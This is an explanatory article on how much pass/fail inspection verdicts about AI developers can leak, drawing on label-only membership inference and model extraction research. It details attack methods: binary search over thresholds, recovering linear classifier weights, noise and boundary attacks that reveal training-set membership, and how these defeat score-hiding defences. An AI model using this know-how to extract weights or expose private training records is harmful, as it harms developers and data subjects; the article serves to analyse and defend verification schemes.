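# What pass/fail verdicts can reveal: lessons from label-only membership inference and model extraction

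## Labels, verdicts and the secrets at stake

Label-only attacks extract information about a machine-learning model using only the class it assigns to each input. Researchers have used them to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and to reconstruct a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. These attacks are also relevant to the inspection of AI developers, because several recent proposals would let an inspector see everything but report only "pass" or "fail", on the assumption that such a short answer cannot reveal much.

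Suppose two rival companies have agreed not to train on texts about building biological weapons. One of them, the developer, lets an inspector into a locked room that holds its newest model, the training data and the records of the training run. The inspector searches the data, tests the model and sends the rival one word, "pass" or "fail". The rival wants to know whether the developer is keeping the agreement, but it would also like to know how large the model is, which publishers sold the developer their archives, and what made the last training run so cheap. The developer will accept the inspection only if the verdict reveals none of these other facts. A single question about weapons texts poses little risk. But inspections recur and agreements have many clauses, and after two hundred questions, some of them worded by the rival, the shortness of each answer would no longer be enough to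 reassure the developer.

### Verdicts and hard labels

A *verdict* is the one-word answer, pass or fail, that an inspector gives to a stated question about a developer's model or data, such as "fail" on "Is the training data free of weapons texts?" The *inspector* is the person or AI system that sees the confidential material and issues verdicts, for instance an engineer on loan from a standards body. The *recipient*, here the rival, gets the verdicts and might try to learn more from them than the parties agreed. A *query* is one question to a model or an inspector, together with its answer, such as a photograph sent to an image classifier and the label "cat" that it returns. Queries are *adaptive* when the asker chooses each one based on earlier answers. For example, after hearing that the training run took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the rival asks whether it took fewer than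 10^25.

A classifier computes a score for each possible class. A *hard label* is the single class it outputs, without a score, such as "cat" rather than "cat, 93 per cent". *Membership inference* means determining whether a given record was in a model's training data, for example whether a hospital's diagnostic model was trained on a particular patient's file. *Model extraction* means using a model's outputs to reconstruct its weights or build a copy that behaves like it. For example, a competitor might query a paid classifier to build its own equivalent. The US standards agency NIST lists both as privacy attacks in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

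A verdict and a hard label have the same structure. A classifier with secret weights θ turns an input x into a label f(θ, x), and an inspector with access to a secret s turns a question q into a verdict v(s, q). An attacker who knows x and the label can try to infer θ, just as a recipient who knows q and the verdict can try to infer s. Both functions are coarse because an enormous number of different secrets would produce the same answer. But someone who can change x or q slightly and ask again can find the point where the answer flips, which narrows down the secret.

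Membership inference and model extraction are the two families of attack that have tested how much label-only answers reveal. Early membership attacks relied on confidence scores, since models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) instead distorted each input and checked whether the label changed. It reports that this worked as well as attacks with access to the scores, which undermines hiding the scores as a defence. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, reports that existing label-only attacks typically need many queries. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) claims the first practical demonstration that labels alone are enough to extract a functionally equivalent copy of a network. It tested image classifiers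 trained on small standard datasets, and acknowledges that the attack remains impractical for networks with many neurons.

Verdicts differ from labels in ways that help both the developer and the rival. Two differences help the developer. A label that names one of a thousand classes can carry up to ten bits, while a verdict carries at most one. Anyone with an account can also send a public classifier any input they like, whereas an inspection question would normally need the developer's consent. The rival benefits because an inspector can ask about the training data directly. A classifier's label reflects that data only indirectly, so an attacker may need many labels to guess whether it includes one patient's file, but a single verdict can answer the question "Is this file in the training data?"

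A single verdict can also combine the results of many tests. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models how a regulator might check that AI companies delete data on request, treats a company as compliant only if it passes all of a series of independent inspections. Under that rule, a pass reveals the result of every inspection, while a fail reveals only that at least one went wrong. A developer that expects always to pass should therefore consider what a pass discloses.

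### What a developer has to lose

An in-depth inspection exposes a lot of information about a developer. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) survey ten ways of checking compliance and describe inspections of AI developers that would include interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and potentially code reviews. They expect some governments to find this intrusive. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the industry most wants to protect model weights, algorithms, and training and user data. Training compute, the number of operations spent on a training run, is also sensitive because a rival could use it to estimate how much money and hardware went into a model.

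These secrets differ in size by a factor of trillions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses Llama 3.1 405B as its example for weights. Meta has published this model's 405 billion parameters, so it serves here only to illustrate size. A full copy at 16 bits per parameter takes about 6.5 trillion bits. The paper also cites preliminary work in which a thief compresses stolen weights to about one bit per parameter and then restores lost performance with further training, which would reduce the total to about 400 billion bits. Wasil and colleagues put the compute for the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 operations. A rival that wants only the order of magnitude, and considers eight powers of ten possible, needs three bits to identify the right one. The other sizes below are calculated from assumed examples, at eight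 bits per character of text.

| Secret | What a rival might want | Rough size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Individual record | Whether one patient's file is in the training data | 1 |
| Individual record | The text of that file, one page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 |
| Training compute | The power of ten, out of eight candidates | 3 |
| Training compute | Two significant figures over the same range | 10 |
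| Data sources | Which of 1,000 publishers supplied text | up to 1,000 |
| Methods | Whether the developer uses one known technique | 1 |
| Methods | A 200-character description of a new technique | 1,600 |
| Methods | Ten megabytes of training code | 80 million |
| Weights | A heavily compressed copy of a 405-billion-parameter model | 400 billion |
| Weights | A full copy of the same model | 6.5 trillion |

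Since n verdicts can come out in at most 2^n different ways, they can reveal at most n bits. Any plausible number of inspections therefore seems too small to expose the large secrets at the bottom of the table, though it could expose the small ones at the top. But a secret's size is a poor guide to its value. The weights are the largest secret and probably the most expensive one, yet a developer could lose a lawsuit over a single bit that confirmed it had trained on a pirated library. The sizes also assume that a rival starts out knowing nothing about the secret. A rival that already has a good estimate of the training compute needs fewer than three bits to be sure of it.

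### Who proposes inspection with restricted output

Restricting the verdict doesn't limit what the inspector remembers. A human engineer who has spent a week with a competitor's training code cannot forget it. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed, compare three ways of running the tests. Fixed software leaks little, but its developers have to foresee every case. Human auditors can follow up suspicions, but any intermediate results they receive weaken confidentiality, so the parties might have to physically isolate the auditors, who would be volunteers. AI auditors could also follow up suspicions, and the parties could wipe the AI auditors' memory afterwards.

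Scher and Thiergart reach a similar idea by considering what testing requires. A serious evaluation of a model may take repeated experiments and some retraining with direct access to the weights, and a state would find it hard to trust a foreign government's staff with that access. They suggest that two countries jointly build an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that would test each side's models inside a data centre that both trust. Because both countries would have helped design it, each could have some confidence that it was competent and had no hidden way to smuggle secrets out.

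The main thing left to control is then what leaves the room. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues consider the developer's worry that tests kept secret to stop it from rigging its model could be a cover for theft. They answer that the developer can confirm that the tests output very little, for instance only "pass" or "fail", which leaves little bandwidth for extracting anything. They add that the testing program could bar access to individual weights, or that the testers could show the developer more of the tests and accept that it might then find ways to cheat. Elsewhere they describe options ranging from giving auditors one yes/no result about compliance to giving them unlimited intermediate findings, and they advise the developer to monitor both the content and the quantity of what leaves.

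The bandwidth argument holds for a single test, but the bits add up over a series of tests, and some designs would produce very long series. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that one country writes and another must run on all inputs and outputs of its AI models. Only a small amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", would go back to the country that wrote it. If every result went back separately, a service with a million requests a day would send a rival up to a million bits a day. A "not permitted" result could also lead to further disclosure, because the flagged material could then go to a closer inspection, perhaps by a multinational committee cut off from outside networks.

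The most explicit design for an AI inspector comes from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose what they call Trusted Capable Model Environments, in which a machine-learning model plays the part of a third party that everyone trusts. The participants agree beforehand on the model, on the exact prompt, on the form of the inputs and on the list of allowed outputs. To find out which of two people is richer, for example, each enters a number and the system can print only "first" or "second". Cryptographers solved that problem long ago. The authors have in mind questions too loosely worded for cryptography, and one of their examples is very nearly the inspection in the locked room. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores private user data safely, and the business wants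 its secrets to stay put. The model reads the code and the database under a prompt that both have approved, it can change nothing, and it can answer only "YES" or "NO". Both parties get a notification if the answer is "YES". (Silence is informative here as well, since it means "NO".)

Confidentiality in this scheme depends on three properties. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one run to the next. The system must fix in advance which information can flow where, and participants must be able to verify this. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting guarantees are heuristic, and so weaker than the proofs behind cryptographic protocols. They think this is partly unavoidable, because nobody can map a request in ordinary language precisely onto a mathematical function.

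Statelessness stops secrets from travelling inside the model, a leak that a human inspector cannot close. But a stateless inspector also has no record of its earlier answers, so it cannot detect when a question that is harmless by itself completes a pattern begun by earlier ones. The recipient, meanwhile, keeps a record of the answers. Some other part of the system would have to count the questions and decide when to stop, and the proposal does allow for a trusted party with limited authority over which queries to run.

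None of this is ready for use between adversaries. Baker and colleagues think AI auditors may become feasible, but that it is unclear when they will be capable and reliable enough. They expect the hardware-based parts of their scheme to be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The weak point is the sealed area of a chip that is supposed to stop the computer's owner from reading what happens inside. Chip makers already sell versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, Intel reports that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in its own and AMD's versions during 2024. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of the wider class of AI systems that work on secret data and release only a harmless result as "medium", and estimated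 that development would take one to four years, or until late 2028 at the latest. They also warn that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, a problem that is hard to solve through engineering.

Shumailov and colleagues call the properties they need "only partially achievable" at present. The chips they discuss, Nvidia's H100 and H200, have no built-in way to guarantee statelessness, so operators would have to use measures such as cutting the power between runs. In a small test of competence, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random graphs, each with a proposed colouring in three colours, and asked it to output "YES" only if no two neighbouring points shared a colour. It was right 35 per cent of the time. When it answered "YES", it was correct in 83 per cent of cases, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the valid colourings. An inspector with that record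 would fail most of the developers who had kept the rules. The model dates from 2024, so its score is no guide to current systems. The researchers also noticed that it wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly by itself.

Auditors have made no more progress than engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessment of the leading AI companies, sets out levels of assurance and suggests that the highest may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. It acknowledges that the existing auditing literature does not define that level well.

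Scher and Thiergart call several of these designs "zero-knowledge", which can suggest more protection than the designs offer. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else about it. They acknowledge that they use the term more loosely. Even a perfect protocol that met the strict definition would tell the recipient whether the claim is true, and a patient recipient needs only to collect such verdicts to infer more.

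## What can be proved about learning secrets from yes/no answers

### Counting the outcomes

A series of k pass/fail verdicts can come out in at most 2^k ways, so if there are more than 2^k possible secrets, at least two of them must produce the same verdicts and can't be told apart. The same limit applies to adaptive queries, where each query can depend on earlier verdicts, because the number of possible verdict strings is still at most 2^k.

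The same count limits guessing. Let p be the probability of the most likely secret, which is the recipient's best chance of guessing correctly before seeing any verdicts. Afterwards, the recipient follows a rule that assigns one guess to each string. The probability that a given string occurs and its guess is right is at most the probability that the guess is right, which is at most p. Summing over all 2^k strings gives at most 2^k × p, so each verdict can at most double the recipient's chance.

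A rival that knows one of 1,000 publishers sold the developer an archive, and thinks them all equally likely, has a 0.1 per cent chance of guessing the right one. Nine verdicts can raise this to at most 51.2 per cent. Ten can raise it to certainty if the inspector will answer any question. The rival numbers the publishers from 0 to 999, writes the numbers in binary, and asks whether each of the ten digits of the right number is a 1. A random 128-bit encryption key is far safer, because twenty verdicts raise the chance of guessing it from 2^-128 to at most 2^-108, or about 3 in 10^33.

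*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. It proves that a yes/no answer leaks at most one bit. This bound also holds if a rival chooses what to guess after seeing the answer, if a near miss counts as a success, or if the rival gets several guesses (the chance without the answer must then allow for the same near misses and number of guesses). A developer can therefore use the bound without knowing what the rival wants to learn.

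But a limit on the factor by which verdicts can raise an attacker's chance of guessing a secret is weak protection when the secret is easy to guess, since one verdict can raise that chance from 50% to 100%.

The count also has to include everything the recipient can observe. If the inspector may decline to answer, each query has three outcomes, and twenty queries have about 3.5 billion possible sequences of outcomes instead of about a million. Timing can also leak information. Issa and colleagues cite an attack on SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote logins, in which the intervals between keystrokes cut the number of passwords to try by a factor of at least 250, an unintended leak of about eight bits. An inspector's delay reveals nothing extra if it depends only on the verdict, such as a day for a pass and a week for a fail, but it does if it depends on the size of the training set.

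### Predictable verdicts

Most developers that agree to an inspection expect to pass it, and a verdict that everyone expects reveals little. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) notes that, for a fixed procedure without randomness, the information in an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the recipient expects a pass with probability 99 per cent, a pass reveals 0.0145 bits and a fail reveals 6.64. Weighted by their probabilities, these average about 0.08 bits. If each pass is still 99 per cent likely after the earlier ones, 200 passes in a row reveal less than three bits in total, which is less than half of what a single fail reveals.

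A verdict that carries little information on average can still double a rival's chance of guessing a secret, which is the most any single pass/fail verdict can do. Suppose a rival thinks the developer used one of 100 training recipes, all equally likely, and the developer fails if it used recipe 37 and passes otherwise. The verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average. Before seeing it, the rival has a 1 per cent chance of naming the recipe. A pass leaves 99 candidates and a fail identifies the recipe, so the rival's overall chance rises to 0.99 × 1/99 + 0.01 × 1, or 2 per cent.

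*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains the discrepancy. Average bits are a suitable measure for an engineer who will use a channel many times, but an adversary may see only one output or a few. Issa and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith that shows how much the two measures can differ. Applied to a 128-bit key, the example compares two programs. The first prints the whole key if the key, read as a number, is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints "1". The second always prints the first 17 bits. The first program is slightly safer by average bits, leaking 16.2 against the second's 17. But it reveals the whole key one time in eight, while someone who knows the first 17 bits has only one chance in 2^111 of guessing the rest.

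### Thresholds and adaptive questions

The question "Did the training run use more than 10^24 operations?" yields at most one bit, and asking it again adds nothing. If the rival can change the number in the question, it can work out how many operations the run used. Suppose it knows only that the total is between 10^20 and 10^28. It asks about 10^24, then about 10^22 or 10^26 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range of exponents. Three verdicts narrow the range to a single power of ten. Ten verdicts narrow it to 1/128 of a power of ten, which gives the total to within about 2 per cent. This method is called *binary search*, and it comes close to the counting bound because each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. It works on any quantity that an inspector compares with an adjustable threshold. For example, seven verdicts of the form "Does the model score above T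 per cent on the pathogen test?" give the score to the nearest whole percentage point.

The method requires a fixed quantity and correct answers. A wrong answer at the start permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the range, which is one reason to consider adding noise to verdicts.

Choosing questions adaptively, with each one based on earlier answers, helps greatly when the questions are about thresholds. To distinguish 1,000 possible values, a rival that chooses this way needs ten questions, while one that must submit its whole list in advance needs all 999 thresholds between the values. The publisher example had no such gap because the rival could ask about binary digits in any order. The benefit of adaptive questions therefore depends on which questions are permitted.

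Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a limit on the gain from adaptive queries. When answers involve no randomness, asking every question that an adaptive strategy might ask reveals at least as much as following the strategy. If there are few possible questions, banning adaptive queries therefore achieves little. In one of their examples, an attacker tries to find a patient among ten hospital records by asking for his postcode, age and discharge date. Full identification takes 3.32 bits. An adaptive strategy of two questions (not the best one possible) yields 2.45 bits on average, and asking all three yields 2.92.

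Boreale and Pampaloni also show that, for systems described compactly by a logical formula, it is NP-hard to decide whether any single permitted question leaks anything. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A developer that agrees to a broad class of questions may therefore have no general way to check in advance that all of them are harmless.

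### Learning a rule from its labels

Computer scientists were studying how to learn from yes/no answers decades before anyone used the method to attack commercial models. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin analysed a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by asking about it. In a "membership query", the learner names an element and receives one bit indicating whether it belongs to the set. (The term is unrelated to membership in training data.) For example, if the set contains all the pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second, the learner names two hands and finds out whether the first wins. An attacker who sends a chosen input to a two-class classifier and reads the label is in the same position.

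The number of queries a learner needs depends on how many possible sets there are and how they overlap. Suppose the unknown set contains one string of n binary digits. Each "no" rules out only the string the learner named, so an unlucky learner needs 2^n − 1 queries. For n = 10 that is 1,023 queries, although the counting bound is only ten. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys the measures of structure that theorists have used to predict how many queries a learner needs.

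Exhaustive search is still a threat when there are few candidates. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* describes an adversary that knows most of a record and wants the missing value. The adversary tries the possible values, starting with the most common, until a membership inference test returns "yes". With 20 possible diagnoses and a perfect test, an adversary that knows the rest of a patient's file needs at most 19 verdicts to learn the diagnosis. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) gives a method for turning membership tests into reconstruction from a list of candidates. It works however the model is trained, but the test must be accurate enough on a distribution constructed in the proof.

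Angluin also studied equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and receives either "yes" or "no" with a counterexample, a case that the proposal gets wrong. She gave a method for learning rules that combine conditions with "and" and "or" but never "not", such as a filter that blocks a document containing both A and B, or both C and D. For one family of these rules, with 40 conditions joined into 21 clauses, her method needs at most 862 queries, counting both equivalence queries and plain yes/no queries. If the learner gets only yes or no answers, any method needs more than a million queries in the worst case. An inspector that attaches the offending document to a "fail" verdict may therefore disclose far more than one that returns only the verdict.

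In 1991, Eric Baum presented an algorithm that learned a neural network from the labels of inputs it chose (recounted in Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*). He proved that, for networks of up to four neurons, the algorithm would with high probability find a copy that disagreed with the original on only a small share of inputs, in a time that grew manageably with the size of the problem. He also gave preliminary evidence that it could work for up to 200 neurons. Attacks on deeper networks came much later, but they also rely on choosing their inputs.

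### Recovering a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "positive" if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows how to recover the weights from labels when the features can take any numerical value.

The attacker starts with one input that the classifier labels positive and one that it labels negative. It changes the positive input's features one at a time to match the negative input until the label flips, which takes at most d queries. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. Since only the relative sizes of the weights affect the label, the attacker can call this weight 1 (or −1, depending on which way the label flipped). It then uses binary search along the same feature to find an input almost exactly on the decision boundary,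 and moves that feature by one unit so that the total is one unit away from the threshold.

From this position the attacker can measure every other weight by moving that weight's feature until the label flips. If the flip takes a move of size t, the weight has size 1/t, because the weight times the move must make up a gap of 1. For example, a weight of 0.5 needs a move of 2. To find t, the attacker doubles the move until the label flips, then narrows the range by binary search. Each extra halving adds roughly one bit of precision.

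With b bits of precision per weight, the whole attack takes about d × b queries, plus a few per feature to find the right range. For 1,000 features and 16 bits, binary search takes 16,000 queries. Finding the starting feature takes up to 1,000 more, and finding the ranges takes another 3,000 if each weight needs three queries, for a total of about 20,000. The counting bound shows that no attack could do much better. Once the scale is fixed, the classifier has 1,000 unknown numbers (999 weights and the threshold), and learning 16 bits of each takes at least 16,000 yes/no answers.

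This efficiency depends on being able to change an input by small amounts. When features are either present or absent, like words in an email, the attacker cannot approach the boundary gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is then NP-complete, so no fast general method for it is known.

Their attacker, however, only wanted to disguise a spam message with as few changes as possible, and didn't need the weights for that. They tested this on two linear spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. An attacker that could add or remove any of 23,000 English words needed a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. Restricting it to the 1,000 most common words reduced these figures to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the disguises used at most 17 per cent more changes than the minimum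 possible, although these figures leave out the 16 to 28 per cent of runs in which the attack never got started. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to classifiers in which one class occupies a convex region, again without reconstructing the boundary. An attacker may therefore succeed with far fewer queries than it would need to recover the whole secret.

### What labels can never determine

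Some facts about a model stay hidden however many labels an attacker collects. A classifier's label is the class with the highest score, or *logit*. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number, or adding the same function of the input to each, doesn't change the order of the classes at any input. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that labels therefore cannot determine the logits uniquely. For example, if the logits of two classes differ by 0.4, the standard conversion to probabilities gives 60 per cent confidence in the predicted class. Multiplying both logits by ten raises this to 98 per cent without changing the label.

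Yes/no answers also cannot uniquely determine a network's weights. A ReLU neuron, a common type, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights leading into such a neuron, along with its constant term, and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's function unchanged. Carlini and colleagues add that their attack cannot find the weights of a neuron that does not affect the decision boundary.

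For this reason, researchers often judge an extraction by *functional equivalence*, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label. A thief that only wants a working classifier doesn't need the original scale. The ambiguity also doesn't protect a developer from an inspector that can see the logits. If the inspector answers yes/no questions such as "Is the model more than 90 per cent confident about this image?", a series of answers at different thresholds would reveal the model's confidence, which its labels don't show.

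### Differential privacy

The counting bound loosens with every verdict. For individual training records, a developer can obtain a limit that does not, by training the model with a randomised procedure that satisfies *differential privacy*. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

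P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of an outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the record has no effect on the distribution of models.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of models for which an attack would declare a particular record to be a member. If D contains the record, P[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true positive rate. If D′ is the same dataset without it, P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

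true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 0.27 per cent of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit of nearly 300 per cent, which is no restriction. The definition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so a matching limit applies to "non-member" answers. If δ is zero and there are equal numbers of members and non-members, the two limits together cap an attack's accuracy at 73 per cent for ε = 1 and 99.97 per cent for ε = 8. Actual attacks may be much less accurate than the cap, but the guarantee alone does not imply that they will be.

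The formula uses the same two rates that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, recommend for judging attacks. They argue that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, because average accuracy does not show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. If there are equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack that flags 55 per cent of members and 45 per cent of non-members is 55 per cent accurate, which is barely better than guessing for any individual. An attack that flags 10 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of non-members has almost the same accuracy, but 99 per cent of the people it flags are members.

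The guarantee extends to verdicts that an inspector computes from the protected model alone. Any such verdict divides the possible models into those that pass and those that fail, and the definition already covers every set of models. Each possible string of verdicts from a series of adaptive queries also corresponds to a set of models, so the limit on what a recipient can infer about one record stays the same however many verdicts it collects. The argument also holds if the inspector makes random choices, as long as they don't depend on the training data.

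Differential privacy protects other secrets much less. It assumes the attacker may see the whole trained model, so it does not limit the theft of weights. It also gives weak protection to large groups of records. For 1,000 documents from one publisher, the factor e^ε applies 1,000 times, which for ε = 1 leaves a limit too loose to hide whether the publisher was a source. The limit also does not cover an inspector that searches the training data itself, because its verdicts depend on more than the protected model. Those verdicts can reach a true positive rate of 100 per cent with no false positives, however much noise the developer added during training.

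## Experiments that recover training-set membership from labels

Without differential privacy, no theorem usefully limits what a model's labels reveal about a single training record. Whether a record was in the training data is one bit of information, so a single label could in principle reveal it, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

The leak begins with *overfitting*. A model goes over its training records many times and learns both general patterns and quirks of those records. Only the general patterns help with new records. In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16, a common type of image classifier, on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model labelled all of its training photographs correctly but only 75.6 per cent of new ones. On CIFAR-100, which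 has a hundred classes, the figures were 100 and 29.6 per cent.

Overfitting also affects how a model labels inputs close to a training record. A photograph from the training set tends to keep its correct label under more noise or a larger rotation than a new photograph. An attacker that sees only labels can measure both effects.

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer.

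### The gap attack

The simplest attack gets one label per record from the model and compares it with the correct label, which the attacker has to know. If they match, the attacker declares the record a member, and otherwise a non-member. The idea comes from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. Later researchers named it the gap attack because its success depends on the gap between a model's accuracy on training records and on new ones.

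Suppose half of the records that the attacker checks are members. The attack is right about a member whenever the model is right, and right about a non-member whenever the model is wrong. Averaging the two gives

attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

The attack's accuracy is 1/2 + (1 − 0.756)/2, or 62.2 per cent, for the VGG-16 model above and 85.2 per cent for the CIFAR-100 model. Against a model that scored 99 per cent on its training records and 96 per cent on new ones, the attack would be 51.5 per cent accurate, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

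Against the CIFAR-10 model, the attack finds every member but also classifies three-quarters of the non-members as members, so a positive result is very weak evidence of membership. A single wrong label, however, is strong evidence that a photograph was not in the training set, because this model hardly ever mislabels a training photograph.

### Altering the input

To improve on the gap attack, the attacker has to query the model on more than the record itself. Choquette-Choo and colleagues send the model altered copies of the record and check which ones it still labels correctly.

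For images, the alterations come from *data augmentation*, the practice of adding shifted or rotated copies of each image to the training data. One version of the attack sends the original and two copies, rotated by the same angle in opposite directions. Another sends the original and copies shifted by a total of d pixels, which takes 4d + 1 queries. To learn which lists of right and wrong labels are typical of members, the attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into the surrogate, so it can train a small classifier to recognise members by their lists, and then use that classifier on the target.

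The size of the alteration matters because a tiny rotation changes almost no labels and a large one changes most of them, whether or not the image was in the training set. On CIFAR-10, attacks using rotations of one to eight degrees or shifts of one or two pixels beat the gap attack by at most three or four percentage points.

Random noise also works on other kinds of data. The attacker makes hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of the record, either by adding a little noise to every number or by flipping each yes/no entry with a small probability. If the share of copies that the model labels correctly exceeds a threshold tuned on the surrogate, the attacker declares the record a member.

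### Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

Noise gives a rough idea of how far a record lies from the decision boundary. A boundary attack measures the distance more directly. It starts from any input that the model labels differently from the record, then moves along the boundary, checking labels as it goes, until it can get no closer to the record. The remaining distance is its estimate, or zero if the model already mislabels the record. The attack classifies a record as a member if its distance is above a threshold.

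For logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, this distance is as useful to the attacker as the confidence score. The model computes z = w·x + b from a record x, a list of weights w and a constant b, and its confidence in the positive class is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). On the decision boundary, z = 0 and the confidence is 50 per cent. The distance from x to the boundary is

z / ‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence) / ‖w‖,

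where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If ‖w‖ is 2, a confidence of 93 per cent corresponds to a distance of 1.29, and 99 per cent to a distance of 2.30. Labels cannot reveal ‖w‖, so the attacker cannot convert a distance into an exact confidence. But ‖w‖ is the same for every record. Ranking records by distance therefore puts them in the same order as ranking them by confidence, and an attack that applies a threshold needs only the order.

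Deep networks have no such formula. Choquette-Choo and colleagues guessed that the relationship would still roughly hold, because networks behave almost linearly near the data, and they tested this.

### Labels compared with scores

They attacked models trained on three image datasets and four tabular datasets. The attacker knew the target's architecture and training method, and had separate data from the same source. Half the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The label-only column below shows results from the boundary attack for the image datasets, and from the noise attack with 10,000 queries per record for the tabular ones. All results are percentages.

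| Dataset | Training records | Gap attack | Label-only attack | Attack with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 30,000 | 83.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| Texas (hospital records) | 10,000 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 84.0 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 10,000 | 67.1 | 87.4 | 86.1 |
| Location (places visited) | 1,600 | 72.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
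| Adult (census records) | 10,000 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 59.9 |

Removing the scores never lowered the attacker's accuracy by more than four percentage points. The boundary attack combined with shifted images reached 89.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, slightly above the attack with scores, though the researchers did not try the same combination with scores. Much of the accuracy came from the gap attack, which reached 83.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 with one query. Thousands of further queries added 4.5 points there, and 10,000 queries added nothing on the census records.

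On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the attack that uses confidence scores. The noise attack did best with fewer than 300 queries, and even with fewer than 100, the label-only attacks beat the gap attack by four points. At one commercial service's prices at the time, 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limiting queries per customer would help, since an attacker can open several accounts.

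The same attacks defeated defences that only disguise the scores. MemGuard adds noise to the scores to mislead membership attacks, but never changes the label. It pushed the attack with scores down to 50 per cent on MNIST and on all four tabular datasets, while the label-only attacks did as well as before because the labels were the same. Even the gap attack now beat the attack with scores. Anyone who has the scores can read the label off them, so an attack with scores should never do worse than the gap attack. It did so here only because its designers had tuned it on undefended models. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore propose the gap attack as a check on any defence. If an attack with scores does clearly worse than the gap attack, the defence is hiding the leak without stopping it. An inspector that reports whether a model got a test record right, but not how confident it was, protects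 the training data no better than MemGuard does.

Li and Zhang (2021) studied boundary attacks in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*. Their attacker chooses the threshold without a surrogate model, by measuring how far random inputs, which are almost certainly non-members, lie from the decision boundary. The attacker classifies an input as a member if it lies further from the boundary than most of the random inputs.

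### One query per record

Boundary attacks confuse members with records that are easy to classify. A sharp photograph of a ship on open water may lie far from the model's decision boundary whether or not the model trained on it. In *You Only Query Once*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the boundary attack on the tenth of records furthest from the boundary, half of which were members. The attack was right at most 54 per cent of the time.

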